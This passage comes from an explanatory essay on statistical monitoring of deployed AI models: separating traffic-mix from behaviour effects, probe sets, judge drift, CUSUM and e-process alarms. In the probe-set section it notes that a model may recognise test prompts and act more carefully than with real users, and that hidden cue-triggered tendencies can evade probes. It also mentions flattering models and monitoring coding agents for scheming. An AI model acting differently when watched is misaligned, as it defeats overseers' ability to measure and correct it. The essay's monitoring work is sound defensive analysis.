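| Conversations after | 560 | 1,440 | 2,000 |
| Expected flags after | 11.2 | 4.8 | 16 |

The model handles each kind of question as well as it did before, but the behaviour rate has gone from 0.5% to 0.8%.

Usually the traffic mix and the model's behaviour both change a little, and the operator needs to know how much each contributed to the overall change. Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates, because a town full of pensioners will have a high death rate even if its people are healthy for their age. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating the two effects. It still appears in demography textbooks, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015).

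Let $w_j$ be the share of conversations of type *j* and $r_j$ the failure rate on that type, with 0 for the period before the change and 1 for the period after. The change in the overall rate *R* is then

$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_j (w_{j1} - w_{j0})\,\frac{r_{j0} + r_{j1}}{2}}_{\text{mix effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (r_{j1} - r_{j0})\,\frac{w_{j0} + w_{j1}}{2}}_{\text{behaviour effect}}$$

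In the flu example, the mix effect is $0.18 \times 2\% - 0.18 \times 0.33\% = 0.3$ percentage points, which is the whole rise, and the behaviour effect is zero.

Suppose instead that the health share only doubles, to 20%, but the failure rate on health questions also rises, from 2% to 2.67%. The overall rate is again 0.8%, but the formula now assigns 4 of the 6 extra flags to the mix and 2 to behaviour. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies the method to the labour market, mainly uses a version with three parts. Here, that version would assign about 3.3 flags to the mix alone and 1.3 to behaviour alone. The remaining 1.3 arise because there are more health questions and each is also more likely to fail. The two-part formula divides this remainder equally between mix and behaviour.

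A shift in the mix is much easier to detect than a change in behaviour, because every conversation counts towards the shares and very few are flagged. A normal day's sample contains 200 health questions, give or take about 13, so a day with 560 clearly has a different mix. The 11 or so flags among those 560 are much weaker evidence about behaviour, since chance could easily make them 8 or 14. To allow for the mix, the operator can multiply the day's number of conversations of each kind by the baseline failure rate for that kind, then add the results to get an expected number of flags. If the expected count is 16 and the judge flags 17, there is no sign that the model has got worse.

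A change in the mix of cases can greatly lower a model's score. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) studies credit models, which banks judge by how well they separate borrowers who will repay from those who won't. When it reversed the proportions of two groups of borrowers in synthetic data from 70:30 to 30:70, the model's score fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, almost entirely because of the change in mix.

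A change in the traffic mix can also hide a real deterioration. If the failure rate on health questions doubled to 4% while their share of traffic fell to about 4.5%, the count would stay at 10. An operator who splits the count by topic only after an alarm would never notice, because the unchanged count would not trigger one.

The result depends on how the operator sorts the conversations. If users move from asking about colds to asking about overdoses, and both count as "health", the formula will count the shift as a change in the model's behaviour. Finer categories reduce this problem, but each contains fewer flags, so its failure rate is noisier. A new kind of use has no baseline rate. In the credit paper's synthetic data, the arrival of a new group of borrowers accounted for a fall from 68.9% to 55.0%, and the paper treats this separately from a shift between existing groups.

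Even if a mix effect explains the rise, the company may have contributed to it. A model that flatters people may attract more of the personal conversations in which flattery does harm.

### Holding the prompts fixed

A probe set uses the same prompts every time, so a change in user traffic cannot explain worse results. The cause must be the model, the software around it, the judge or luck.

Ordinary prompts make a poor probe set for rare behaviour. A thousand of them would produce on average 5 failures at a rate of 0.5% and 8 at a rate of 0.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It's better to choose prompts that the model often gets wrong. With 400 prompts and a failure rate of 20%, the expected count is 80, with a standard deviation of 8. If failures on these prompts rose by the same proportion as in the running example, the expected count would be 128, six standard deviations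 above 80. But failures on hard prompts may not rise in proportion to failures in real use, so a probe set is better for detecting a change than for measuring how much harm it does.

A probe set also covers only the uses its designers thought of. Sheahan describes a user whose request for an Excel macro could have meant deleting either some cells or whole rows. The assistant supplied code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost data. The mistake became obvious only when the user came back to complain, which can't happen in a single-prompt test. In another of her examples, the assistant ended eight turns in a row by asking whether it should go on, and each of those turns would have passed a test on its own.

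Most probes open a fresh session and finish within minutes, so they are particularly weak at detecting problems in long sessions. Such probes would have missed the bug that Anthropic found in idle Claude Code sessions. Probes also have to reach the model the same way users do, because a test through the API bypasses any fault in the product around the model.

A model may also recognise a test prompt and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Prompts copied from real conversations are harder to recognise, but an old probe set may have ended up in the training data. A probe set may also lack the cue that triggers a hidden tendency like that of the models Dubiński and colleagues trained on bad code.

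Finally, the score may not measure the behaviour that changed. Bajaj cites research by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

A well-known argument about whether ChatGPT was getting worse depended on the choice of test questions. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that the model had got worse, as they already suspected from using it.

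The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) noticed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that neither version could really do the task and that the model's default guess had changed.

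They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which companies regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. A model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. They thought the code-writing task had a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues had counted an answer as a failure if it wouldn't run exactly as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct, so the June version lost marks for adding explanatory text around its code.

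In October 2023, Chen and colleagues published a revised version with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the results on the primes carried over from the first version, as the published figures suggest, subtraction gives its accuracy on the composites:

| Test set | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | about 70% | nearly 100% |
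| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The same update looks like a collapse, a big improvement or a moderate decline, depending on the questions.

The March version got 70% of composites right, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it got almost all of them wrong. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor used harder numbers. They excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called any number with those endings composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the mixed set, the same as the March version.

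That doesn't prove that the March version worked this way, and its written reasoning is open to interpretation. Both sides reproduce its answer for 19,997, which contains a list of possible prime factors followed by the statement that none of them divides the number. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model never did the divisions.

GPT-4's behaviour had still changed. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to think step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 mostly didn't, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same when they repeated the test. On another task in the revised paper, counting "happy numbers" (defined by repeatedly adding up the squares of a number's digits), GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The answer to that task is a number, so a switch from "yes" to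 "no" can't explain the fall. GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks. James Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

For someone monitoring bad behaviour, whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it matters mostly when choosing a repair. If the ability is intact, a different prompt may still elicit it, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor later summed up the GPT-4 case. Users whose prompts have stopped working have a problem either way. The dispute also shows why a probe set needs questions with different right answers. If every prompt in a safety test is a dangerous request, a model that has started refusing everything will get a perfect score.

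### Fifty tasks a day

Even a well-chosen probe set gives different results from day to day, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. MarginLab, a group independent of the AI companies, runs Claude Code every day on a set of programming tasks and publishes the share it completes. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem prompted the project.

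The tracker runs 50 tasks a day. With a normal pass rate of 58%, the 95% margin on a single day's result is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{50}} \approx 0.137$$

or about 14 percentage points either way. A day at 46% and a day at 70% are both consistent with an unchanged product. Pooling several days helps. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports the thresholds that the tracker later displayed: 13.8 points for one day, 4.8 for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 for four weeks' 1,400.

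In January 2026 the tracker reported that Claude Code had got worse. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied in an online discussion that the company had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. Many readers took this reply as confirmation of the tracker's report.

The fault was real, but the tracker was poorly suited to detecting it. Three days of testing covers 150 tasks, which gives a margin of about 8 points, so even someone who knew which days to check could not have distinguished a smaller drop from noise. In a weekly average, which includes four normal days, the pass rate on the three bad days would have had to fall by 11 or 12 points to stand out. Anthropic didn't say in its reply how much damage the fault had done. The fault may have caused the alert by itself, or the alert may have come from a small drop combined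 with bad luck.

In the same discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, the family of coding tests that the tracker's tasks belong to, criticised the sample size and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Running each task five times would reduce the daily margin to about 2.5 points. MarginLab's developer agreed that the daily results were too noisy to be very useful and said that 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. At that rate, running 300 tasks five times, or 1,500 runs, would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

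The 14-point margin is probably too wide if the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, because the formula treats each task as a fresh draw with a 58% chance of success. Suppose Claude Code always passes 20 of the tasks, always fails 12 and has an even chance on the other 18. The average is still 58%, but only those 18 results vary, so the margin shrinks to about 8 points. Operators can estimate the actual margin by running the whole set many times in one day, before they suspect a change.

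Other kinds of variation make the results noisier than the formula implies. The SWE-bench co-author mentioned overloaded servers as one possible source. Some programmers objected that if Claude gives worse answers when the servers are busy, a tracker ought to measure that. They have a point, but to tell a bad hour from a bad day, a tracker would need runs spread over the day rather than one daily run.

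The tracker also uses the newest release of Claude Code every time. This matches what customers get, but a new release can change the score even if the model stays the same. To distinguish the effect of a new release from a change in the model, MarginLab would have to run an old release alongside the new one.

### When the judge changes

Programming tasks come with tests that decide whether the code works. Flattery and unsafe advice need a judge, which can change as well.

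A more capable judge can raise the measured rate of a problem even when the product hasn't changed. Sheahan compared three generations of OpenAI models as judges and found that the more capable ones were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 conversations in the daily sample contain the problem. A judge that catches half of them flags 10. If the company replaces it with one that catches 80%, the count rises to 16 overnight and stays there, which appears on a chart as a level shift.

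*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to catch such changes while monitoring continues. Before monitoring starts, people grade a fixed set of stored answers, called anchors, and the operator keeps those grades permanently. The judge then re-grades one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for instance after every fifth new item. Changes in the product can't affect the stored answers, so if the judge's grades on them shift, the judge has changed.

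For each anchor *a*, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, Li records the gap between the judge's current score $y(a)$ and the human score $h(a)$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{y(a) - h(a) + 1}{2}$$

The baseline is the average of *g* over all the anchors when monitoring begins. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the operator can check at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm. One e-process tests whether the gap has moved from the baseline in either direction, and another tests whether the product's quality is falling.

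The human scores never change, so any change in the average gap between them and the judge's scores comes from the judge. An operator could detect this change without human scores by having the judge re-grade last month's conversations and comparing the new grades with the old ones. With human scores, the operator can also tell whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

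A stricter judge can set off alarms in both e-processes, because it also makes the product look worse. Li handles this with a guard window: after the product alarm goes off, the system waits for *W* more items before attributing the change to the product. If the anchor alarm has already gone off, or goes off within the window, the system concludes that the judge changed. On a service that grades 2,000 conversations a day, a window of 300 delays the verdict by less than four hours.

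The method guarantees that the chance of ever attributing a change to the judge when the judge hasn't changed stays below a limit the operator chooses, which Li set at 10%. It doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when the judge has changed, because that depends on the anchor alarm going off in time. Li tested this case with an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores and a window of 50. With 200 anchors and a re-grading after every fifth item, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and a re-grading after every twentieth item, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48.

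Li then tried two real changes of judge on two public datasets, one of answers from AI assistants and one of summaries. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items with the change after item 300. To test a silent upgrade, Li replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient and raised most average scores by between 0.02 and 0.07. The anchors detected the change in all 60 runs on the assistant data and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. The method never mistakenly flagged the product, but this was a weak test. As Li acknowledges, the product monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have set it off.

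The harder test gave the same judge a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23. This did set off false alarms about the product. Li ran the test 120 times on each dataset, and in half of those runs the product itself had also got worse.

| Guard window | Wrongly blamed on the product, assistant answers | Wrongly blamed on the product, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
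| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The paper's abstract gives the perfect result on summaries as 240 out of 240, but the runs in its results add up to 120. The method did better on summaries because the strict prompt lowered scores more there and the anchors reacted sooner.

In the runs where both the product and the judge had changed, Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict, because nobody can trust the product alarm until someone has re-checked the judge. That is reasonable, but a correct verdict can then leave a real fault in the product undiscovered. The monitor also missed genuine declines in the product when the judge was fine, finding 41 of 60 on the assistant data and 56 on the summaries.

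Li's approach would need some adapting for the running example. Li's judge scores each item on several scales, so a stricter judge lowers many scores at once. A judge that only flags rare problems provides much less evidence of a change in strictness. It could add 6 flags a day by wrongly flagging 3 more in every 1,000 harmless conversations, but at that rate it would add less than one flag, on average, each time it graded all 200 harmless anchors. The anchors would have to include many borderline cases, where a small change in strictness changes the verdict.

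The anchors also need new human grades if the company changes its mind about what counts as flattery, because a judge that follows the new standard will disagree with the old grades. Li pools all topics, so it will take longer to detect a judge that has become stricter about only one topic, such as medicine.

Li compared the anchor e-process with what Li describes as the usual industry practice, a rolling z-test. The z-test checks whether the average of the most recent scores differs from the baseline at the 5% level, and repeats the check whenever a new score arrives. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the assistant-data streams and 67% of the summary streams, compared with 3% on both datasets for the anchor e-process. Li also tried an older method, the Page–Hinkley test, after calibrating it on streams without any change. On the assistant data, it kept false alarms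 down to 8% but also detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

The z-test fails because it is run repeatedly. One test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a stream of 1,200 items with an anchor after every fifth item creates up to 240 chances for one. False alarms also accumulate, more slowly, for anyone who compares MarginLab's result with the daily threshold each morning.

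## How can a monitor check every day without too many false alarms?

An operator who tests the previous day's conversations at the 5% level every morning has the same problem as Li's rolling z-test. If the system's behaviour doesn't change, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* days is $1 - 0.95^n$. That is 51% after two weeks, 79% after a month and 99% after three months.

An operator could instead pool all the data since monitoring began and test the growing total each day. False alarms still build up, but more slowly, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites 1969 figures from Armitage and colleagues that put the chance of at least one false alarm at 14% after 5 tests, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

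Medical statisticians studied this problem because doctors wanted to look at trial results before the trials ended. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed in 1974 that looking ten times raises a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. His correction works when the number of looks is fixed in advance, but the number of daily checks on a deployed system isn't fixed, because the system has no planned end date.

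A monitor can limit false alarms by making the threshold stricter at every check, so that the error chances add up to 5% however long monitoring lasts. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tried giving each day a share of that 5% that shrinks with the square of the day number. On day 100, such a test would raise an alarm only for a result with a probability of about three in a million without drift. The correction wastes information because it ignores the overlap between one day's data and the next. In their simulations, it gave looser bounds at every sample size than a method designed for continuous checking.

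### Adding up the evidence

It is more efficient to carry the evidence forward from day to day. Suppose the operator wants to catch a rise from 10 flags a day to 16. For a day with *X* flags, the operator can compare the probability of that count when 16 is normal with its probability when 10 is normal. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the ratio is

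$$\frac{e^{-16}\,16^X / X!}{e^{-10}\,10^X / X!} = 1.6^X e^{-6}$$

and its logarithm is

$$\ell(X) = 0.47X - 6$$

Each day's score starts at −6, and each flag adds 0.47. A count of 13 or more makes the score positive, which is evidence for a rise, while a lower count is evidence against one. The score averages −1.3 on normal days and +1.52 after the rise.

Simply adding up the scores would work badly. After 100 normal days the total would be around −130, and a real rise would need almost three months to bring it back to zero. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed never letting the total fall below zero. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is

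$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + 0.47X_n - 6)$$

with an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a chosen threshold, here 6.9. The table follows it through four normal days and then six days on which the expected count is 16.

| Day | Flags | Day's score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 9 | −1.77 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.83 | 0 |
| 5 (rise begins) | 17 | +1.99 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 12 | −0.36 | 1.63 |
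| 7 | 19 | +2.93 | 4.56 |
| 8 | 14 | +0.58 | 5.14 |
| 9 | 16 | +1.52 | 6.66 |
| 10 | 21 | +3.87 | 10.53 (alarm) |

At 1.52 a day, the sum takes about 4.5 days to reach the threshold of 6.9. It usually overshoots, so the average delay is nearer 5 days. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms (see the betting argument below). The true average for this CUSUM is longer, probably over 5,000 days.

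An operator could instead judge each day separately and sound the alarm at 22 flags or more, a simpler rule that industrial engineers call a Shewhart chart. False alarms would occur about once every 1,400 days, but a rise to 16 flags a day would go unnoticed for 11 days on average. The rule works well when the rise is large enough to show in a single day.

The 1,000-day guarantee holds only if the baseline is right. A baseline estimated from 30 days of counts has a standard error of about 0.6 flags, so the true daily average could easily be 11 instead of 10. The average time between false alarms would then drop to roughly 500 days. Flags that cluster on certain days also cause more false alarms than the formula predicts.

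The operator must also decide in advance what size of rise to look for. The next table gives approximate average delays, in days, for the CUSUM above and for one tuned to the actual rise, both with a threshold of 6.9.

| Expected flags after the rise | CUSUM tuned to 16 | CUSUM tuned to the actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80 | 35 |
| 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A rise to 12 is below the break-even count for the CUSUM tuned to 16, so its total tends to fall back towards zero and it raises an alarm only after a run of high days. For larger rises, the tuning matters very little.

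### What "fastest" means

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between delay and false alarms with simulated data whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, which is far too small a change to see on a chart. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations later. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

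To compare methods fairly, statisticians fix how often false alarms may occur and then look for the shortest delay. The delay depends on when the change happens and on what the data looked like beforehand. A CUSUM that is at 5 when the rate goes up will raise an alarm sooner than one at zero. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging each method by its worst case, which is the largest expected delay across all possible start dates and earlier histories. For the CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero.

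Lorden showed that the CUSUM is close to the best possible method by this standard when false alarms are rare, and later proofs established that a slight variant is exactly the best. Any method that allows at most one false alarm every *A* days on average has a delay of at least roughly

$$\frac{\ln A}{D}$$

where *D* is the average daily score after the change, here 1.52. (Statisticians call *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Doubling the time between false alarms from 1,000 days to 2,000 therefore costs about half a day of extra delay, and increasing it tenfold costs a day and a half. Fewer false alarms are cheap to buy in this example, but much less so for small rises. For a rise from 10 flags to 12, *D* is only 0.19, and the tenfold increase costs 12 days.

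Lorden's criterion treats all days of delay alike and assigns no penalty to a false alarm. Albert Shiryaev's formulation assigns a penalty to both delay and false alarms.

### Betting against the baseline

An e-process measures evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with \$1 and bets against the claim that the behaviour rate is 0.5% or lower. If the next conversation is flagged, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.6. If not, it is multiplied by 0.997. When the rate is exactly 0.5%, the average multiplier is

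$$0.005 \times 1.6 + 0.995 \times 0.997 = 1$$

to within rounding, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. A normal day with 10 flags in 2,000 conversations turns \$1 into 27 cents. A day with 16 flags turns it into \$4.60. These multipliers are likelihood ratios, and the logarithm of the gambler's money is the running total of the daily scores without Page's floor at zero.

Large winnings are unlikely if the claim is true. Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching \$20 and has probability *p* of ever getting there. The plan is worth at least $20p$ dollars on average. Since the game doesn't favour the gambler, the plan can't be worth more than the original \$1, so *p* is at most 1 in 20. The general result is Ville's inequality, which states that an e-process has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ if the claim is true. An operator who raises an alarm only at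 \$20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, even when checking every minute.

A single gambler is nearly useless for finding a late change, though. Thirty normal days would reduce the dollar to about $10^{-17}$ dollars, and a real rise would then take four weeks to bring it up to \$20. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by sending in a new gambler with a dollar every day. An e-detector combines the gamblers' holdings. Adding them up gives the Shiryaev–Roberts version, and taking only the largest gives the CUSUM, exponentiated so that 6.9 becomes about \$1,000.

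After *n* days the gamblers have brought *n* dollars to the table, so in a game that doesn't favour them their expected total is at most *n*. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches \$1,000, they must have been playing for at least 1,000 days on average, which is the guarantee. The richest gambler never has more than all of them together, so the CUSUM reaches \$1,000 no earlier than the total does, and the guarantee covers it too. With the counts in the table above, the total is about \$1,570 on day 9, when the richest gambler has \$780, so the Shiryaev–Roberts version sounds a day earlier than the CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when the operator can't work out a tighter threshold for the CUSUM.

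An average of 1,000 days between false alarms is a much weaker guarantee than a 5% lifetime limit. If false alarms arrive at random at that rate, there is a 31% chance of one in the first year, and one will certainly come eventually. An operator can get the lifetime limit by giving the gamblers smaller stakes that total no more than \$1. For example, the gambler who starts on day *j* can receive $1/(j(j+1))$ dollars, which on day 365 is less than a thousandth of a cent. If a rise to 16 flags began that day, this gambler would need about 10 days to reach \$20, whereas one starting with a full dollar would need 4.5 days to reach \$1,000. The delay is longer for later changes. For a service that may run for years, I think the average time between alarms is the more sensible guarantee, as long as someone can investigate a false alarm with little effort.

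An operator who doesn't know how large a rise to expect can average several e-detectors, because the average is also a valid e-detector. Averaging four, tuned to 12, 14, 16 and 20 flags, delays detection of a rise to 16 by at most about a day.

E-detectors can also work without an exact model of normal data. Shin and colleagues tested one on eight seasons of point differences for the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no game's difference would exceed 80 points and that a poor team's average was −1 or lower. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

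### Tests built for deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that ignores harmless changes in a system's inputs. The operator chooses an error measure, such as the share of wrong answers, and a tolerance. The test computes an upper limit for the error rate before deployment and a lower limit for the average error rate since. It sounds an alarm when

$$\text{lower limit since deployment} > \text{upper limit before deployment} + \text{tolerance}$$

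The lower limit stays valid however often the operator checks it, so the test can limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm.

One test of the monitor used a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently trigger an alarm. Shifting the digits sideways did, though a person would arguably find this the least disruptive of the three changes. In a separate test on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused harm.

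The choice of limits matters a lot for a behaviour as rare as the one in the running example. With 100,000 conversations graded before deployment, Hoeffding's inequality, a simple standard method, would put the upper limit about 0.43 percentage points above the measured 0.5%, so the test could not reliably detect a rise to 0.8% even with no tolerance. Methods that account for how little a rare outcome varies shrink that margin to about 0.06 points, and Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend such methods.

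Their test also reacts slowly to late changes because it averages over the whole period since deployment. Suppose 100 normal days pass before the rate rises to 0.8%, and the tolerance is 0.1 points. The overall average doesn't exceed 0.6% until 50 days later, and the test needs still more time before it raises an alarm. A single week at 0.8% would raise the average by only 0.02 points and would almost certainly go unreported. An operator who cares only about lasting damage might accept that, but a permanent rise can also go unreported for months. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that starting a new test at every step turns their method into a change detector, much like the daily gamblers.

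The test needs correct labels, which usually means paying people to grade answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from another model. They use the human labels to correct the model's errors:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{model's rate on unlabelled items} + (\text{human rate} - \text{model's rate on labelled items})$$

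If the judge model finds errors in 10% of the unlabelled answers, and on the labelled ones it finds errors in 12% while people find them in 9%, the monitor subtracts the 3-point difference and estimates an error rate of 7%. The monitor recalculates this correction at each step, so a judge that becomes stricter doesn't bias the estimate, although a poor judge makes it noisier.

In their language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small question-answering model with one human label and 15 model labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with 530 using the human labels alone. Stronger labelling models helped more. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and automatic adjustment of how much to rely on its labels, the alarm came at step 450, which cut the delay from 250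 steps to 170. This is a useful improvement, but the tests allowed a 25% lifetime chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The method would also work poorly for rare behaviours. If 0.5% of conversations were bad, people who graded 100 random ones a day would find a bad one only every other day, too rarely to correct a judge reliably.

Both methods assume that the operator knows what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for text and images that might change in unexpected ways. Before each new item arrives, the system uses the earlier ones to pick a feature that has probably become more common. It then bets that the next item will have that feature. The payoff is the difference between the item's score and the average score in a calibration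 set, a sample collected before monitoring began.

Suppose the system bets that restaurant reviews have begun to mention the atmosphere more often, and half the calibration reviews mention it. With a bet size of 0.4, a review that mentions the atmosphere multiplies the winnings by $1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.2$, and a review that doesn't mention it multiplies them by 0.8. The system may bet on a different feature after every item, provided it chooses the feature without using the next item or the calibration set.

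Zhou and colleagues tested several adaptive monitors on restaurant reviews in which mentions of atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, and on photographs of birds. They also tested them on notes from the University of California, San Francisco, written by an AI scribe, which drafts records of medical appointments. With the same false-alarm setting, the adaptive monitors generally found the changes sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. On the reviews, the fastest version used a language model to suggest features in plain English. It did better than a fixed monitor that was given a description of the correct topic, because translating that description into a numerical measure had worked poorly.

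On the scribe notes, the fastest monitors compared numerical summaries of the text, but the plain-English version gave the hospital's staff more to act on. It showed that doctors were restructuring drafts and cutting unnecessary text less often, which matched rheumatologists' reports that a recent update had improved the notes. The alarm had detected a real improvement. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the features a monitor identifies may only accompany the true cause.

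The false-alarm guarantee is exact only for a very large calibration set. In the paper's tests 30 items were enough, but the features studied were common. A sample of 30 has an 86% chance of containing no example of a behaviour with a rate of 0.5%. If the sample contains none, a monitor that bet on that behaviour would gain from every flag and never lose, even if nothing had changed.

### When there is almost nothing to count

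The most serious behaviours may be too rare for daily counts. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user. Bad responses to these messages are rarer still, but even the messages themselves would appear only about once every five days if an operator graded 2,000 random messages a day. A CUSUM with the same 6.9 threshold would need about 90 days to detect a doubling of that rate.

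Hospitals monitor rare events such as deaths after surgery by updating the sum after each patient, a method that *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes as a Bernoulli CUSUM. In the running example, each flagged conversation would add 0.47 and each unflagged one would subtract 0.003, so a sudden cluster could trigger the alarm before the end of the day. Another approach tracks the time between events. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) notes that waiting for a day's total always delays detection, but adds that research had not yet examined how time-between-events methods handle temporary rises. Both approaches are limited to the information in the sample, so a filter that takes little compute and selects likely cases from all of the traffic would do more to shorten a 90-day delay.

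A change in traffic can also look like a change in behaviour if an operator counts events instead of computing a rate. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) gives a test for whether two streams of events have the same rate at every moment, even if that rate varies with usage. A company that kept a small share of users on an old version could use the test to compare the versions continuously.

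For the most serious behaviours, the normal count may be zero. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions in which its staff used coding agents. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the monitor catches every case, finding none in 10 million sessions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10 million. When the baseline is zero, operators should investigate a single confirmed case rather than wait for a sum to reach 6.9.

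### Watching many things at once

Companies usually monitor more than one behaviour. Tracking 20 behaviours in each of 10 user groups means checking 200 counts a day. If each count produces a false alarm once every 1,000 days on average, the operator gets one about every five days.

A simple remedy is to multiply the \$1,000 threshold by 200. The sum must then reach 12.2 instead of 6.9, so a rise from 10 flags a day to 16 takes about 8 days to detect instead of 4.5. Splitting the sample delays detection much more. If the 2,000 conversations are divided equally among 10 groups, each group normally has one flag a day, and a 60% rise in a single group would take about 80 days to detect. The higher threshold accounts for 35 of those days.

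Statisticians who run many tests often limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are wrong. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this conflicts with the usual guarantee on the average time between false alarms. Any monitor for which that average is finite will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing ever changes. If the operator stops to report at that moment, every finding in the report is false.

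A monitor can avoid the conflict by giving up that promise and raising the threshold over time, but late changes may then take a long time to detect (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026). Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose letting the error grow with the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call "error over patience". An operator who wants at most 5% false discoveries in a report made within 400 days would set the daily error allowance to $0.05/400$.

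Their procedure ranks the *K* counts by the strength of the evidence. With a daily allowance of $\alpha$, it reports the top *r* if each has winnings of at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

using the largest *r* that works. With 200 counts and an allowance of 1 in 1,000, a single changed count needs \$200,000. If ten change together, each needs only \$20,000, which takes about 6.5 days instead of 8 in the running example. Faults such as a bad update often affect many behaviours at once, so this saving could matter in practice. An operator who only needs to know that something has changed, and not where, can often get an alarm sooner by combining the evidence from all the counts.

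### What an alarm tells the operator

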